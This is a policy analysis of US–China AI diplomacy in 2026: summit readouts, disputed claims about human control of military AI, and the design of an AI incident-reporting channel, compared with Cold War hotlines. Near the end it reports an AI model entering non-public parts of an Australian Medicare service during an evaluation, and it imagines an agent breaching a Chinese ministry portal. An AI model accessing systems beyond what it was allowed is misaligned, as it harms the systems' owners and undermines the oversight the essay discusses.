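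Trump was partly right about China. According to Xinhua's readout of the White House talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. He also wanted humans to keep control of it. He said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a mild reference to American technology restrictions. The Business Times presented Xi's remarks as a call for safeguards, and they were, but he is not reported to have asked for any binding limit on what companies may build. According to the readout, Trump told Xi that AI matters to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it, which is compatible with opposing new rules.

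The two governments published their results separately. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. On Saturday, Xinhua published China's list of eight points, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The sixth point covers police cooperation on drugs, the seventh covers AI, and the eighth covers two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

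The passages on AI are nearly identical. Each government reported a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a next exchange in the autumn and a channel for communicating about incidents. Officials must have agreed on the text beforehand, as they had before Lima. In June, the Asia Society had written that the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The September texts added two more, although the governments have only agreed to set up the channel, which is worth much less than having a working one. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

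The result was also more than MacCarthy and Schonander had thought realistic in July. Triolo had suggested a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft, and they had replied that this was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments had agreed on the communication part of such a mechanism, but had not published any red lines.

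### What "super intelligence" means here

The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in their name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes both, shows that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI", which is why the dialogue has two names.

Trump introduced the new term because he disliked the old one. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. China has not confirmed this, and there is some evidence against it. China's list does not include the agreement, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in the point where the new term would have applied. In November Xinhua used the Chinese for "super intelligence", but only when reporting Trump's remarks, while Xi's remarks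 in the same readout refer to artificial intelligence.

The name "superintelligence" could cause trouble because researchers already use it for AI far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American text would limit the dialogue to systems that do not yet exist, and an accident with an ordinary AI agent would not be an "SI incident". The administration uses the term for AI in general, so its officials presumably mean the same thing as the Chinese, but a later administration, or a lawyer trying to avoid a commitment, could use the researchers' definition.

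The two governments' accounts also differ slightly on timing. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Both called it the "next" exchange, so they apparently regarded New York as an earlier one.

### The foreign ministry refers a question elsewhere

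On 28 September Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the AI dialogue and other frameworks, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. He repeated China's argument from Geneva that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

The ministry said less about the arrangements. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested that the reporter ask the "competent department" on the Chinese side but did not name it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

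Spokespeople often use this answer to avoid a question, so it may mean only that nobody had fixed a date. But in 2024 the foreign ministry would have been the competent department, since it announced the Geneva talks, supplied the chair and published the readout. Mao's answer fits the other signs that responsibility had moved. It most likely moved to the commerce ministry, because that ministry speaks for the trade consultations and had already described the New York session, but the NDRC is another possibility. American officials preparing for November may have known which department was in charge, but the public did not. The choice matters because the two ministries would bring different experts and complaints.

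On 23 October, Wang Yi told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This went well beyond the September agreement, which covered only exchanging views and reporting incidents, and it conflicted with Trump's wish to leave AI where it was. No published account of the next summit describes Trump accepting such rules.

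### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit, their third meeting of the year. Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng attended on the Chinese side, as they had in Washington. Neither government is known to have issued a detailed text on AI, and the sources for claims about what the presidents agreed vary widely in quality.

Bessent made the most important claim the next day on CNBC. He said the trip's main achievements included an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

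These versions would have different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a gun used AI to choose its target, it would break a rule that humans take part in *any* military decision, but not a rule about *major* operations. If a general launched a swarm of drones that then selected its own targets for six hours, it would comply with the rule about launching, because a human was involved at the start. Both armed forces could probably accept the narrowest version without changing much, while the broadest would rule out weapons that they already use or are developing.

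*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. If Bessent's account is accurate, the presidents went further than Biden and Xi did in Lima, where the agreed sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments' readouts included the Lima sentence in matching words, while the only source for the Shenzhen agreement is a television interview in which one American official worded it in three different ways.

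The evidence for the reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety is weaker still. The claim appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which summarises other outlets' news and does not specify the guardrails. The article also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into its definition. Since they had not defined superintelligence, they are unlikely to have agreed on detailed limits for it. They may have endorsed the general idea of guardrails, or someone may have used that term for the principle of human control.

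The table compares these claims with Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the meeting.

| Point | Where it comes from | In the Chinese readout? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding against AI safety risks through communication and coordination | Chinese readout | Yes, as a proposal by Xi |
| Keeping AI under human control at all times | Chinese readout | Yes, as a proposal by Xi, about AI in general |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Chinese readout | Yes, as a proposal by Trump |
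| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance | No |
| The dialogue and its November round | September texts | No |
| The incident channel | September texts | No |

China's readout is therefore compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. An official who wants AI to stay under human control would presumably want this in the armed forces too. China had used similar language in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which is also a reason to doubt that Xi's remark was a new concession. China may have had its own reasons to leave out an agreement on military AI, but it published the Lima sentence on the day the presidents agreed to it.

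The readout omits several other subjects that mattered to Washington. A second Reuters report, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), lists the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls among them. Both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", though the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timeline. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that the United States had gained nothing strategically from the meetings. Her judgment was mainly about Taiwan and technology restrictions. It does not apply easily to AI safety, because an agreement that prevented an accident would benefit both countries.

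Bessent also argued in the CNBC interview that American companies had to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the agreement on military AI was unrelated to this competition. He also discussed the limits on Nvidia's chips, but as a matter of American policy rather than as part of any bargain over safety.

### Did the November session take place?

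On 17 November Bessent still expected talks on advanced AI that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the talks as due that month, so it evidently did not count that meeting as the promised exchange.

No public report that the session took place appears to have come out by early December 2026. The two governments most likely missed their date, since each had published something within about a day of the talks in Geneva and New York, and both had an interest in showing that the September agreement was working. Specialists may still have met or spoken by video without an announcement, as in the technical-level conversations Rubio had mentioned, and the word "exchange" is loose enough to cover that.

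Xi had told Trump in Shenzhen that communication between their teams needed to keep up, according to the Xinhua readout. He was speaking of the whole relationship, but the remark would apply well to AI. The leaders could next press their officials at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December.

A delay of a few weeks would not mean the dialogue had failed. In August 2024 China promised a second round only "at an appropriate time", and none followed. In 2026 both governments named a month, so outsiders can at least tell when a session is late.

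### How the new talks differ from Geneva

The table sets the Geneva meeting beside the New York session and the agreements that followed it.

| Part | Geneva, May 2024 | New York and Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Officials from the NSC and the State Department, and a department head from the Chinese Foreign Ministry | The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier |
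| Setting | A separate meeting on AI, lasting seven hours | One subject within a round of trade talks |
| Subjects | The risks of advanced AI, approaches to safety, global governance and development | AI-related issues, including a formal dialogue and an incident channel |
| Left out | Washington refused in advance to negotiate over export controls or to discuss joint research | Neither government announced exclusions, but neither listed chip controls as a subject |
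| Published | Two readouts, with each side's complaint about the other | A few sentences on the session, then nearly identical texts after the summit |
| Next meeting | No date | November 2026 |
| Concrete result | None | Agreement to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel |

The largest change since Geneva is the seniority of the negotiators. Bessent can take a question directly to Trump, and He Lifeng has negotiated for Xi through eight rounds of trade talks. The chairs in Geneva could report what they had heard but had no authority to settle anything new. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng got their presidents' approval within a week.

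It is much harder to tell whether technical knowledge also improved. The Geneva readouts named the agencies that took part, while the published accounts of New York name only Bessent, He and Greer, though specialists may also have attended. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned that political weight would help only if each side also brought people who understood the models, and there is no public evidence that the New York talks met this condition.

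The trade channel also has a drawback, because officials who are also negotiating over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths can easily make progress on AI depend on one of those issues. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept out of the safety talks, and so did McGuire, who favours tighter controls. So far the published results do not show that either government has traded a promise on AI for a concession on goods. The separate dialogue agreed in Washington would make such bargaining somewhat harder if it meets and people other than the trade negotiators run it.

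The public knows even less about what the delegates said in New York than about the Geneva talks, which several participants later described to journalists. The record of the September 2026 talks shows hardly any disagreement about AI, although American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation earlier that month. Bessent and He may have dealt with that dispute in private or left it for the dialogue due in November.

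## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the most specific thing the two governments have agreed on in three years of AI talks. Each has published one sentence about it, and neither has said who would answer a call or what would justify making one.

### From a proposal to a sentence

After meeting He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that he presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, said only that the talks had been "not bad" and had covered AI. Stanciuc adds that Greer told reporters the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking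 equipment. The governments' published accounts of the session are less firm on this point.

A day later Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open an "incident line", according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. Beijing confirmed the agreement only on 26 September, after the Washington summit, when Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two official sentences, which both refer to a "bilateral communication channel". Neither uses Bessent's word "notification". A communication channel allows a government to report an accident but does not oblige it to, and the softer wording may have made it easier for China to agree within a week.

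Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a nonprofit in New York. According to The Straits Times, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's text of the speech, adds that each side would send prompt alerts about its own models. China's sentence contains neither point, so for now they are American expectations.

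### Voluntary notices or binding rules

Researchers had been working on such a channel before the governments announced one. After the Beijing summit in May, Karson and Koh published a provisional design, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They would make every notice voluntary and limit it to technical facts. Intelligence, accusations about who ordered an attack, and arguments over AI policy would go elsewhere. They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, and reply that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which is some evidence that China believes it needs the channel.

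Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with Chinese state television, wants firmer rules. It does not speak for the government, but someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. It wants the two governments to begin by grading risks together, because they cannot coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a major risk or when a model is seriously out of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Without reports, it argues, nobody can build the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing. It also wants more countries to have a say in AI governance, though that has little to do with a channel between two governments.

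Enforcement is the hardest item on that list. Nobody can punish a government for an incident it has hidden, and a penalty for one that comes to light could easily start a new quarrel. But if notices are voluntary, either government can decide that its own accidents don't need reporting. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest regular meetings at which officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information and review incidents afterwards. At such a review, Chinese officials could ask why they had learned of an American accident from a newspaper. That kind of embarrassment is probably the strongest enforcement either government would accept.

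At an event in October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed a smaller first step called "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Discussing an accident that has been in the news gives away no secrets, and the officials would at least get to know each other.

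The governments have publicly agreed only that the channel will be bilateral and will deal with AI incidents. The table lists what else a working channel would need.

| Step | What people have proposed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an incident | Routine sharing of information about incidents (Godek and Elmgren) | Whether companies would have to tell their own government |
| Deciding that it is serious | Effects on national security (Bessent, September); a shared grading of risks (Yuyuan Tantian); danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | The threshold |
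| Choosing who calls whom | The State Department with the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration (Karson and Koh) | The agencies, and whether anyone would be on duty at night |
| Disclosing information | Technical facts only (Karson and Koh); agreed rules on what to share (Yuyuan Tantian) | The minimum content of a notice |
| Acting in time | Prompt alerts (Bessent, November); a deadline (Yuyuan Tantian) | The number of hours |
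| Responding to a notice | Consultation and review after the incident (Godek and Elmgren) | Whether the receiver must reply, investigate or keep the notice confidential |

### A hypothetical breach in China

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia was angry even though it is an American ally, and a similar accident in China could have worse consequences.

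Suppose that an American company is testing an agent that collects public health statistics. The agent finds a flaw in a portal run by China's health ministry and copies unpublished tables. This hypothetical case differs from the Australian one mainly in the country involved.

The company is best placed to detect the breach, because it has the agent's logs, but it may not read them for weeks. The portal's operators may notice sooner, but they would see only an intruder using an American server, and that intruder could be a runaway agent, a criminal or the NSA. The American government won't know about the breach unless the company or China tells it. Karson and Koh admit that both countries have poor domestic systems for reporting AI incidents, but they think the governments should set up the channel anyway, because waiting could take too long.

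If a Chinese model had broken into an American portal, the break-in could have been even harder to detect, because anyone can run a copy of an open model and its developer has no logs of what the copy does. Bessent's phrase about each country's own models leaves unclear whether Beijing should warn Washington when a criminal in a third country is running a Chinese model.

Once American officials know about the breach, they have to decide whether it is *serious*. By Karson and Koh's definition it is not, since it endangers no life or property and a few copied tables do not require a large-scale response. Washington might also doubt that health statistics affect national security, but Beijing would almost certainly think that an American AI system inside a ministry's computers affects it. Yuyuan Tantian would have the two sides report cases in which a model escapes or goes out of control, which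 could well include this one. A threshold based on damage would therefore miss the accident most likely to be mistaken for espionage. A threshold based on whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack would be safer, even if it meant more calls about minor breaches.

Next, someone in Washington has to call Beijing. At six on a Friday evening in Washington in November, it is seven on Saturday morning in Beijing. Bessent negotiated the agreement, but the Treasury does not run a watch centre for AI accidents. The State Department runs one for nuclear notices, and could ask the Commerce Department's testers to explain what the agent had done. In Beijing, the call might go to the Foreign Ministry or the Cyberspace Administration. A caller who reached the wrong one might wait all weekend for it to consult the other.

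A useful notice would say which portal the agent had entered, when, from which network addresses, what it had copied and whether it was still active. The company might want to withhold the model's name, its abilities and how it found the flaw. Chinese engineers would need to know about the flaw to repair it, but some American security officials might prefer to keep it secret for their own use. Chinese officials would also have good reason to doubt the explanation, because an intelligence agency caught in the portal could blame a runaway agent too. The portal's operators could compare the addresses and times with their own logs. A match would show that the Americans were telling the truth about what had happened, but not that it had been an accident.

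The governments have not said how quickly a notice must be sent. Three months, as in Australia, would be too slow, but demanding a full explanation within an hour would produce guesses. Under the European Union's rules for cyber incidents, important companies must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A similar arrangement could work here, with a shorter first deadline if the agent was still active.

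Finally, the *receiver* has to respond. The Chinese agency could acknowledge the message, save the portal's logs and ask the police not to treat the intrusion as an American attack until engineers had looked at it. It could also publish the notice and condemn Washington, which would be tempting just before a summit or trade talks but would give American officials a good reason not to send another. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of when to send an alert and how to respond to one.

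### Why some hotlines worked

Berkowitz reported that some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each government wrote in its own language. This gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation between two frightened leaders. Operators tested the line every hour.

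The hotline's first important use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could probably see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose. A good notice about a runaway AI agent would likewise explain activity that the other government could probably see and might misread.

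In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to try to make its own weapon harmless in such an incident. The AI channel has no equivalent rule on what to report, and one would be harder to write, because specialists agree much more about what a nuclear detonation is than about what counts as a serious loss of control over AI.

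In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices, such as those about missile launches. Frequent use keeps the equipment working and the staff practised. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on AI for the same reason. They suggest that an American centre for AI incidents could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Commerce Department's AI testers.

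### Calls that China did not answer

The leaders of the United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. According to Karson and Koh, American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. China did not use the defence line during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. Even in normal times, calls on that line require 48 hours' notice.

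These failures do not seem to have been technical. After the United States shot down the balloon, China's defence ministry said it had refused a call because the American action had not created the right atmosphere for one. To American officials, refusing a call for that reason defeats the purpose of a hotline, which they need most when the atmosphere is bad. A faster connection would not change China's reasons for not answering. An officer who answers without instructions may say something the leadership later has to retract, and refusing a call is also a way to protest.

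Karson and Koh would therefore place the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they consider less exposed to political quarrels than the armed forces. That might help in a dispute over Taiwan. It would help less if the AI incident had caused the dispute, as it might if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry. A written notice that can be sent without arranging a meeting may be a better safeguard. Chinese officials could read Washington's explanation, check the facts and say nothing until they had instructions, though Washington would not know what they thought in the meantime.

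Godek and Elmgren cite the military maritime talks, in which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea and in the air, as a more encouraging example. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But the record is mixed. China cut off these talks, among other contacts, in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. Although the talks recovered after twenty months, an emergency line could not be used for incidents that occurred during such a gap.

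At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained how it would fit with the AI channel. Godek and Elmgren would leave physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone straying off course, to the existing defence lines. That division is sensible when officials know what has gone wrong. But in the first hours of a cyber intrusion, they may not know whether a company, a criminal or an army is behind the agent, so they would need to be able to use either line before they find out.
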